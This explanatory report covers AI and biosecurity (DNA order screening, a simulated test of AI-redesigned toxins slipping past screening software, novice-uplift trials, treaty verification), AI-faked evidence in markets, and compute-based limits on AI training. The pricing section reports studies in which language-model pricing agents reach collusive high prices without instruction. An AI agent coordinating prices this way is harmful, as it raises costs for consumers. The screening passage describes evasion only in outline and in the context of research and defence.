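### How DNA firms check an order

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a supplier, which builds the DNA and posts it. A careful supplier first uses software to compare the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If part of the order matches, staff check the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes this process from inside the industry and calls the present arrangement largely an honour system.

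Many suppliers that screen orders belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have about 80% of the world's synthesis capacity, according to *KI-Chefs fordern Gesetz gegen Biowaffen*, a German article. Membership is voluntary. Screening costs money, delays orders and occasionally means turning away a sale, so a supplier that skips it can take business from those that screen. For this reason, Gammack wants the government to regulate his industry. The suppliers are in a prisoner's dilemma much like that of two states that have agreed to limit their arms, except that cheating would mostly harm outsiders.

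Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those would recognise a particular dangerous order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of being stopped, but a buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid the check.

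Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep bad actors from finding out which suppliers might let an order through. But this secrecy means that customers, competitors and foreign governments can't easily tell which suppliers follow the rules, so somebody has to test the suppliers and keep the detailed results confidential.

### Toxins that the software did not recognise

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape, and much of what the protein does depends on that shape. Screening software mostly compares sequences, but AI design tools can propose a different sequence that should fold into nearly the same shape.

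A team led by Microsoft tested, entirely in computer simulation, whether such paraphrases would get past the screening software, and published the results in *Science* in October 2025. *KI-Chefs fordern Gesetz gegen Biowaffen* puts the totals at 72 toxins and more than 70,000 variants. According to the same article, some programs missed a large share of the variants and others missed nearly all of them. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports more cautiously that not all the tools could detect them reliably.

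Before publishing, the team spent ten months working with the makers of screening software and with DNA suppliers to write a patch and distribute it worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. Afterwards, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that computer measures had rated more likely to work like the natural toxin.

That percentage leaves out the variants rated less likely to work, and some of those ratings could be wrong. It is also an average across suppliers, while a buyer faces one particular supplier's software. However, nobody showed that any of the variants was poisonous. *KI-Chefs fordern Gesetz gegen Biowaffen* states that the toxins kept their function, but a simulation cannot establish that. Toxins also do not spread from person to person, so we can learn little about a pandemic from the study.

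Screening with a 3% miss rate can work well if an alarm leads to an investigation. If each order independently had a 3% chance of getting through, a buyer who placed ten orders would get at least one through about 26% of the time. But that buyer would have practically no chance of avoiding an alarm, and would typically set off nine or ten. If the supplier only declines the sale and tells nobody, the buyer loses little by trying again.

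Screening tools are easier to patch than the software in the 2026 cases, where thousands of flaws waited for volunteers to fix them, because a few organisations make most of the tools and took part in the study. A dangerous protein that resembles nothing in the databases is a harder problem, because the software would have to judge what its sequence does. Expert comment collected by the Science Media Centre describes predicting which new proteins could be harmful as a significant challenge for the future.

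### The American rules of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening compulsory for part of the American market for synthetic DNA and RNA, replacing a 2024 framework under which suppliers largely vouched for themselves. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are and keep records for at least eight years.

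The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It improves on the old framework mainly in what happens after an order is flagged. Screeners will report such orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and NIST will send test orders to see whether the checks work. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a reason to watch their own staff.

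The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, new machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. Without this rule, a laboratory with its own machine could bypass the suppliers.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises the views *Science* gathered from biosecurity experts on new US rules for synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins also welcomed it, but they and NTI found several gaps.

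| What the policy leaves out | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Buyers without federal funding | A supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening |
| Orders shorter than 50 nucleotides | Nobody has to check the pieces if a buyer divides a sequence among suppliers |
| Benchtop machines already in use | Makers may offer to replace or buy them back but do not have to |
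| Suppliers and buyers abroad | A buyer can go to a country with looser rules |
| Guaranteed money for NIST | The testing depends on funds that Congress may not provide |
| Other ways to alter DNA | A skilled biologist can modify an existing microbe without ordering a whole gene |

Congress could close the first gap. Members of both parties have introduced bills in the House and the Senate, and large American suppliers have endorsed rules for the whole market. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined an open letter asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping. They warned that AI might erode the knowledge barriers that had kept biological weapons out of reach, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The AI companies have an interest in this proposal, because most of the cost of screening falls on DNA suppliers rather than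 on them. Screening would still be worth having, even if AI models stopped improving.

The gap in screening by foreign suppliers is harder to close. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends putting screening on the agenda of AI talks between the two governments. It describes such an agreement as relatively verifiable. One reason may be that a government could check a foreign supplier by sending it a harmless test order, without inspecting a laboratory or learning any secrets. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that even without a treaty, foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American rules. This would not affect suppliers that are willing to do without those customers.

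### Does AI help beginners make viruses?

Screening guards against people who could use the DNA they receive. Turning a sequence into a working virus takes laboratory skill, and many biologists have seen the need for that skill as a safeguard in its own right. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. However, good answers to written questions do not show that a beginner could do the laboratory work with the model's help.

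Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, tested this in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters turned off. The rest had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

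Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people finished for the trial to measure the effect precisely. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about two and a half.

The group with AI did somewhat better on other measures. It did better in four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Its members also tended to get further through the steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices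 in molecular biology?* concludes that a large effect was unlikely.

Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI came to think AI had helped them less, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, cast doubt on one reading of the trial, which is that biology depends on tacit knowledge that people pick up by working with their hands and that no chatbot can supply. With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the RAND Corporation, they went through the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked closely at one task that began with planning on a computer, where AI should have been most useful.

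The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials for this task. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that hands-on work was the obstacle. But many had also requested wrong materials, and the models had often given people bad advice. According to the notebooks, only 29 people finally used a plan that could have worked. If those 29 are the right comparison, the success rate in the hands-on part was as high as 41%, not 21%.

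Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had received a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work. The task was also only one part of the sequence. Nobody has yet published a repeat of the full trial with current models, so its main result is best read as evidence about the models of mid-2025.

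The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an international group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would give such help, and the Active Site trial suggests that those models gave limited help in practice. The companies still had reason to act before anyone was certain, because a developer cannot recall a model with downloadable weights once people have copied it.

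### AI-designed viruses

In August 2026 *Science* published work from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research centre in California, in which AI designed the complete genomes of 16 working viruses. All of them infect bacteria, and such viruses may help treat infections. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the designs came from Evo 1 and Evo 2, AI models trained on genomes.

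We can infer little from these results about what beginners could do. Experts ran the project in a well-equipped laboratory, and viruses that infect bacteria are much simpler than most that infect people. The results are more relevant to governments and skilled groups, which already have the laboratories and could use AI to attempt designs they could not have worked out themselves. In the arms-limit model, T would rise for a state that could secretly develop a weapon against which only its own troops had a vaccine. No public evidence shows that AI can design such a weapon.

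Automation could gradually reduce how much skill laboratory work requires. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients for making a protein. The cost of the ingredients fell by about 40% over six rounds. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and very few people have access to one like it. The owner of such a laboratory could also check what customers order, as DNA suppliers do.

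### Do the defences improve as fast?

AI can also help detect an outbreak, make a vaccine and find out who was responsible, but each of these depends on slower work in laboratories, hospitals and government agencies.

The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection (Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*). Such a tool would be useful at a border or in a remote clinic if staff there collected samples and knew how to act on the results. American border officers can seize suspicious biological material but lack standard procedures for identifying it (Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*).

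Vaccines have a similar problem, because testing them takes much longer than designing them. In January 2020 the American company Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, after trials in tens of thousands of people. Faster design would have saved at most a few days. AI might help more by preparing vaccines against whole families of viruses before an outbreak, or by speeding up trials and manufacturing. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of its job is to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines. Gronvall told *Science* that governments should put more into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether an epidemic is natural or deliberate.

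Tracing a biological attack to its source was difficult before AI. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect, a scientist at an army laboratory, who killed himself before any trial. A committee of the National Academies later concluded that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax had come from. The attack happened inside the United States and used a known strain, so an investigation in an uncooperative country would presumably be harder.

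The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory group, has warned that AI could help design agents that escape existing methods of attribution, though it says AI could also improve those methods. A microbe with no close relatives in nature or in any collection would give investigators less to compare it with. But its maker may have ordered DNA, bought equipment and used somebody else's AI model, all of which can leave records. The American requirement to keep DNA order records for eight years may help investigators even when the screening software missed the sequence.

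Attribution also deters states more than it deters terrorists, some of whom want credit for an attack and do not expect to survive it. Stopping such terrorists before they attack is far more useful than identifying them afterward.

### An AI system to verify the Convention

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the United States had opposed or avoided formal verification since 2001. Trump spent less than two minutes of his 58-minute speech on it, and the government published no plan.

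American officials gave more detail at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by an observer who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years. Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, said AI could improve members' declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect attacks early, help attribute them and strengthen DNA screening. He discussed verification itself in his last paragraph, but did not mention AI there.

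His list does suggest what data such a system might use.

| Data | What software could look for | Why it might miss a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Members' yearly declarations | Omissions, and conflicts with other records | Many members send none, and a cheat will leave out the secret site |
| Scientific publications | Risky research, or a team that suddenly stops publishing | Weapons scientists rarely publish their work |
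| Trade records | Purchases too large for their stated purpose | Civilian firms buy the same goods |
| DNA orders | Dangerous sequences and unusual customers | A state can make its own DNA |
| Reports of disease | Outbreaks in an unexpected place or season | A secret programme may never have an accident |

AI could do some of this well, because current models can easily read and compare thousands of declarations and papers in many languages, which people find tedious. The approach has a precedent. In the 1990s UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported many tonnes more growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. Iraq could not explain the difference, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had made biological agents.

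The American proposal lacks the inspection powers used in Iraq, where inspectors were present and had the right to ask where the material had gone. Under the Convention, software could flag a suspicious purchase, but nobody would have a right to visit the buyer. Because violations are rare, most alerts would concern innocent laboratories, and clearing them would require some kind of follow-up. AI would therefore increase the need for visits, at least until members had agreed how to resolve its alerts.

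It is also unclear how all members could trust the system. Whoever chose its training data and set its thresholds would influence which countries it flagged, and members would worry about what it could infer from their data. It would help if rivals built the tool together, as Vaynman suggests, but the United States, Russia and Iran are unlikely partners. Members might find it easier to start with software that each government uses to check its own declaration before submitting it. This would reveal nothing extra to anyone else and might lead more governments to submit complete forms.

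Several specialists, including James Revill and Glenn Cross, responded to the speech with cautious interest and outlined how AI might support verification or help with declarations. The Trench is much more sceptical. The United States submitted no working paper to the treaty's meetings that December, and its officials avoided questions about how to make sure the AI worked. The lack of a paper seems the more serious problem, because other governments cannot negotiate over an unwritten proposal.

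### Five days left to agree

The members are negotiating ways to strengthen the Convention through a working group they set up in 2022. Its topics include compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block the result.

When the group met in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026, it had spent 50 working days on substantive matters and had ten left. In his opening remarks the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, cited recent reports of AI-designed viruses as a sign that technology was moving faster than governments' ability to prevent its misuse. Guthrie's daily reports for CBW Events do not mention the American plan for AI verification, which Trump had announced eleven months earlier.

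On the first day of the meeting, delegates refused to confirm wording they had already accepted in informal talks, and the chair sent everyone home early to think about whether they were serious. Smaller groups then made progress, and by the end of the session delegates had accepted 93.5% of the draft report, formally or informally, including almost all of the list of subjects for future talks on verification.

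This percentage makes agreement look closer than it is. Any member can withdraw its consent to a paragraph if the whole report fails, and the text still to be agreed includes some of the hardest questions. Members still disagree about when decisions should need consensus and about limits on trade in biological goods. Iran and Russia had raised objections at earlier sessions. The United States questioned references to "legally binding" measures, although it has promised to lead the enforcement of the treaty.

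The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, said in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". On verification, the draft would set up another working group to develop possible measures, so even a full agreement would not create an inspectorate. Meyer wants the 2027 review conference to be able to put the report's decisions into effect at once, because the one after that is not due until 2032.

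## What happens to trust in markets when AI can imitate the evidence?

A company hiring a programmer it has never met may have only an afternoon to choose, so it has to rely on what applicants send, such as cover letters, samples of earlier work and reviews from past clients. This evidence was useful partly because it took effort to produce, and AI can now produce much of it in seconds.

Reviews, audits, courts and identity checks also help strangers trade. Identity checks make it harder for a cheat to return under another name. All of these depend on documents, which people forged long before AI. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in two Philippine banks, probably did not exist. The banks said the papers showing the money were forgeries.

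### When faking costs less than it earns

Suppose buyers will pay a good seller $100 for a job and a bad one $40, but cannot tell the two apart. A bad seller who passes as good gains g, or $60 here. A good seller can prove herself with a portfolio of past work, which costs her $10 to put together. A bad seller has no such work and would have to fake it, at a cost of c. If c is $80, he would lose $20 by faking it, so he doesn't, and buyers can trust any portfolio they see.

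The economist Michael Spence set out this logic in 1973, using education as his example. A degree can help employers identify able workers even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as less able people find that earning one isn't worth the time, effort and money.

The portfolio separates good sellers from bad ones only while faking one costs a bad seller more (c) than the seller would gain from it (g). If AI cuts c to $1, every bad seller will fake one, and buyers will no longer be able to use portfolios to tell good sellers from bad. If half of all sellers are bad, buyers will then pay no more than the average value of the work, $70. Good sellers, who need $80 to cover their costs, will leave the market. Only bad work will remain, and buyers will pay $40 for it.

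Cheap fakes need not have this result if buyers can catch and punish some of them. Let q be the chance that a buyer exposes a fake, and F the penalty the faker then pays. Faking is worthwhile only if

(1 − q) × g > c + q × F

If faking evidence costs nothing (c = 0) and buyers expose one fake in ten, the penalty F must be at least $540 to deter a fraud that would earn $60. If buyers expose half of the fakes, a $60 penalty is enough. AI therefore shifts the burden from producing evidence to checking it, which someone has to pay for.

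### Job applications on Freelancer.com

The best measurements of this effect come from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers anywhere in the world bid for them by naming a price and writing a short proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses the company's internal records on 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs. The jobs had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

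Galdin and Silbert measured how well each proposal fitted the job by having a language model grade it on nine questions, such as whether the worker understood the goal of the task. They gave double weight to the five questions about the specific job. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker scored zero on those five. They also had records of how long each worker took to apply after opening the job post, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

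Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored proposals, and those who wrote them were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

In data from late March 2024 onwards, the same improvement was worth only $14.85. Tailoring no longer predicted a five-star result, although this finding rests on just 1,659 hires. Freelancer.com had introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and among proposals written with it, the ones workers spent longer on tended to score lower. The average job drew 63 applications, up from 29.

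These observations do not show who lost work, because nobody can observe a worker's ability directly. Galdin and Silbert therefore modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT. They inferred each worker's ability and costs from the bids and the time spent applying, then simulated the same market with proposals that carried no information.

| Outcome | Simulated change |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
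| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' total benefit | −4% |
| Employers' total benefit | Up by less than 1% |

Able workers in the model tend to need higher pay, so they lose out when employers have little besides price to judge them by. Employers lose little because lower wages make up for worse work. The simulation assumes that tailoring loses all its value and that employers gain no new way to judge applicants. On the actual site, the value of tailoring fell by about 42%.

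In practice, employers looked for another signal. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the writing tool on the same site, using 5.8 million bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and an employer contacting the worker fell by 52%, while the correlation between contact and the worker's reputation score, which reflects past reviews, rose by 22%. They found no evidence that the tool changed overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed, but their data end five months after its launch.

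Reputation is harder to fake than a written proposal, but it may be a poor substitute. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything visible on a worker's profile, including reputation, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability that proposals used to reveal. Relying on reputation also hurts newcomers, who have no reviews yet.

Hiring outside such websites may suffer less. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters most, but mainly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters, so it did not get these applicants more interviews. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) points out that applicants' use of AI can also reduce an evaluator's mistakes. This could happen if, for example, employers had been rejecting good engineers for writing poor English.

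### Forged receipts, faces and reviews

A tailored letter written by AI may exaggerate a worker's effort but is rarely a crime, whereas forging a receipt usually is. Gaetano (2026), in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*, reported in June that AI had become the most common way to fake a receipt for an expense claim, replacing templates from dubious websites. This finding ranks methods of forgery and does not measure how many more employees are cheating.

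Insurers give very different accounts of the scale. Zurich's British business found AI-made evidence in one in five fake claims, according to TechRadar's *Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud*. Zurich produced the figure with Quantexa, which sells fraud-detection software, and the article does not explain how they recognised the AI-made evidence. Zurich's count of fraudulent claims was only 22% higher than in 2022. Another British insurer, Admiral, recorded a 71% rise in fraud in 2025 alone and partly blamed AI (Financial Express' *When customers are deceivers*). Both insurers count detected fraud, so better detection would also raise their figures.

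RecentlyHeard's *AI-powered Healthcare Fraud Has Insurers On Their Toes* reports that the US insurer UPMC and the agency that runs Pennsylvania's Medicaid programme had not seen many AI-made fraud attempts. They may have missed some. The article also cites a 2026 study in which radiologists could tell real X-rays from AI-made ones only 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

An insurer can still reject a claim supported by a perfect fake if other details of the claim don't fit. The Finnish insurer Pop Vakuutus told Dagens PS (*Branschen varnar*) that a single image or document does not normally decide a claim. Fake claims made to the insurer Zurich averaged about £25,000, which is enough to justify inspecting the car in person.

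The smallest transactions are the most exposed to faked evidence, because checking the evidence costs more than paying the claim. The Indian food delivery company Zomato noticed a sudden rise in complaints about smashed cakes and found that many came with AI-edited photographs. Financial Express reports that restaurants and delivery workers often bear the cost of such refunds.

Fake identities cause wider damage because nobody can punish a cheat they cannot find. Some are synthetic identities, which combine real details, such as a stolen Social Security number, with invented ones. In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, warned that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, including AI-altered identity documents that criminals used to open accounts. In June 2025 the Justice Department described a scheme in which North Korean workers used the identities of more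 than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at over 100 companies. Microsoft has separately reported that North Korean workers use AI to put their own photographs on stolen documents.

Regulators have found it easier to ban fake reviews than to decide who should be held responsible for them. A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has prohibited buying or selling fake reviews, including those written by AI, in the United States since October 2024. The FTC also took action against Rytr, a writing tool that some subscribers had used to produce tens of thousands of reviews, and barred it from offering a review generator. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set that order aside as an undue burden on AI. Posting fake reviews is still illegal, but the people who do it are much harder to find than a software company.

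### Pricing software that keeps prices high

In all these cases AI makes it harder for buyers to trust sellers. It can also help sellers collude. Firms that agree to keep prices high are in the same position as the two states in the arms-limit model. Each would earn more by secretly undercutting the others, and none can sue a cheat, because the agreement is illegal. Cartels often collapse for this reason. But when software can detect a rival's price cut and match it within minutes, cheating is almost certain to be caught and earns very little.

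To prove price fixing, American prosecutors have to show that firms agreed on prices, so they look for evidence that the firms communicated. In 2015 they charged a seller of posters on Amazon who had agreed on prices with competitors and then written software to carry out the agreement. It is generally lawful for firms to reach the same prices without communicating (*Learning to Charge More*, 2025).

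*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that software could do this by trial and error. The software used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation. After every round, it updates the estimate for the price it just charged, using the profit it earned and its current estimate of the best profit from later rounds. It also occasionally tries random prices.

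The programs in this simulated market could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level, though somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. If one undercut the other, both charged less for a while, then gradually returned to the old price. But they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one price change a day, even 100,000 rounds would take more than 270 years.

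Language models do not need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of AI agents in everyday language to maximise long-term profit, with no hint that they should cooperate. The agents quickly reached high prices, and small changes in the instructions' wording affected how high. To find out why, the researchers reset some simulations and inserted a passage of reasoning about avoiding price wars, after which the agents charged substantially more. An updated version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

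Real competitors differ from one another more than the agents in most of these experiments do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers one feature at a time, using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Competing sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about the present | 10% |
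| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between sellers mostly lowered prices, and so did having four or five sellers. But Fish and colleagues report that prices stayed high when firms used different pricing agents, so the effect seems to depend on how the sellers differ.

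How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested markets for identical goods, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that received only summaries of their own past profits, and periodically chose a range of prices to draw from, moved their prices towards the competitive level. A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

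The evidence from real markets is thinner. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This fits the experiments well, but the software predated language models, and the researchers had to use changes in pricing to infer which stations had adopted it. Airlines including Delta have begun to use generative AI for pricing, but Keppo and colleagues judged in January 2026 that such uses were too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

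### What the courts can reach

Recent American cases concern a more familiar kind of coordination, in which competitors give private data to the same software company. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that it used competing landlords' confidential data to help them align their rents.

RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting liability. According to Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*, the company may no longer market software that uses competitors' sensitive data if the data are less than a year old or relate to active leases, and a court-appointed monitor will supervise it. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). In a separate case brought by renters, a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp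 (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

Appeals courts have reached different results in cases about hotels that use the same pricing software. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of one such case, holding that using the same software was not enough to infer an agreement. On appeal, the plaintiffs did not dispute that the hotels' data were never pooled, according to A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels*.

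On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a lawsuit by guests against Atlantic City casino hotels. The guests allege that the hotels gave one software supplier current, private data on prices and occupancy, then usually followed its pricing recommendations. Baker McKenzie's *Third Circuit revives algorithmic pricing case* (2026) notes that the court did not decide how the software worked or whether anyone had broken the law.

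The Justice Department is also considering criminal charges. Daniel Glad, its acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, said in May 2026 that software "cannot launder collusion". Epstein Becker Green's *Remarks provide DOJ viewpoint on algorithmic collusion and possible criminal liability* explains that charges could follow if competitors took part on the understanding that their private data would be used to set one another's prices. Fish and colleagues quote Glad's warning to companies that "The model did it" is no defence of their compliance programmes.

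None of this clearly applies to two shops whose separate AI agents watch only each other's public prices. The shops share no supplier or private data, and their owners may never have considered cooperating. To ban high prices, a court would have to decide what the competitive price would have been. Regulators could look for signs that an agent punishes price cuts, but *Learning to Charge More* describes programs that keep prices high without doing so. Restricting how quickly agents react or what they can see may be easier, although it would be difficult to hide prices from competitors but not from customers.

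### Who pays to restore trust?

AI agents can now buy and sell for their owners, so knowing who is responsible for them matters more. An agent has no money of its own to seize, and its owner can restart it under another name. In the signalling example, F is zero unless a person or company has to pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

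That rule puts the cost on the company that chose the chatbot and could have tested it. It works less well for an agent whose owner is anonymous or abroad. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the customer sign a digital record of what an agent may buy. A shop can check the signature before accepting the order. To use the protocol, shops and payment companies have to adapt their systems, and customers give up some privacy. The signature does not show that the agent made a sensible purchase, so legal rules are still needed to determine who pays if a seller tricks the agent.

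Signatures can protect receipts too. Since 2017 Austria has required most businesses that take cash to use tills that sign every receipt, and tax inspectors can check the signature using a printed code. The rule was meant to stop shops from hiding sales, but employers and insurers could use similar signatures to reject invented receipts. Shops have to pay for the equipment, and the signature does not stop a customer from claiming for a laptop and then returning it for a refund.

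Escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the seller delivers, protects the buyer from a sewho takes the money and disappears. Freelancer.com handles payments itself, allows the parties to divide a job into stages and charges a fee to settle disputes. Payment in stages limits what either side can lose at once, but workers wait longer for their money. Neither escrow nor staged payment helps an employer choose the right worker.

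A deposit that cheats would forfeit discourages bad sellers from applying, but it can be expensive for honest ones. In the signalling example, sellers would have to put down $540 to deter a $60 fraud that buyers expose one time in ten. If an honest seller had a 5% chance of losing the deposit to a false complaint on each $100 job, each job would cost her $27 on average. Many beginners could not afford the deposit.

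Charging for applications is cheaper but less effective. According to Cui and colleagues, free members of Freelancer.com could submit six applications a month, while an $8.95 plan allowed 100, or about nine cents each. That plan also included the AI writing tool, so the people who paid to apply more often could write their proposals with one click.

Testing applicants in person makes skills hard to fake again, because a worker who cannot program will struggle without AI. For small jobs, though, testing can cost more than the work. After ChatGPT's release, employers in Galdin and Silbert's data seriously considered about 17 applications per job, and the winning bid averaged $108. Paying each of those applicants $10 for a short supervised test would cost $170. Most applicants also live in a different country from the employer, so they would need a supervised test centre nearby. An employer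 could test only the two or three people with the best reviews, but newcomers would then never get the chance to prove their skill.

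## Can limits on AI development be verified?

Governments that wanted to limit dangerous AI would find a rival's models hard to test, because they would need access to the models and nobody has reliable tests for everything a model can do. Most proposals therefore limit the computing power (compute) used to develop a model, which is easier to measure.

Suppose the United States and China agreed to ban undeclared AI training runs of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which they have not done. In training, a model processes huge amounts of data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Developers could still exceed the limit if they declared the run and accepted the agreed checks.

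### Why count computing power?

An AI developer needs data, methods and chips. A cheat can copy data and methods or hide them on a disk, but chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the best ones. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms supply the fast memory that goes with them. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count nearly every new AI chip.

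Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A training run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 30,000 H100s would need 96 days, and the chips would draw roughly 30 megawatts throughout, about as much as 25,000 American homes.

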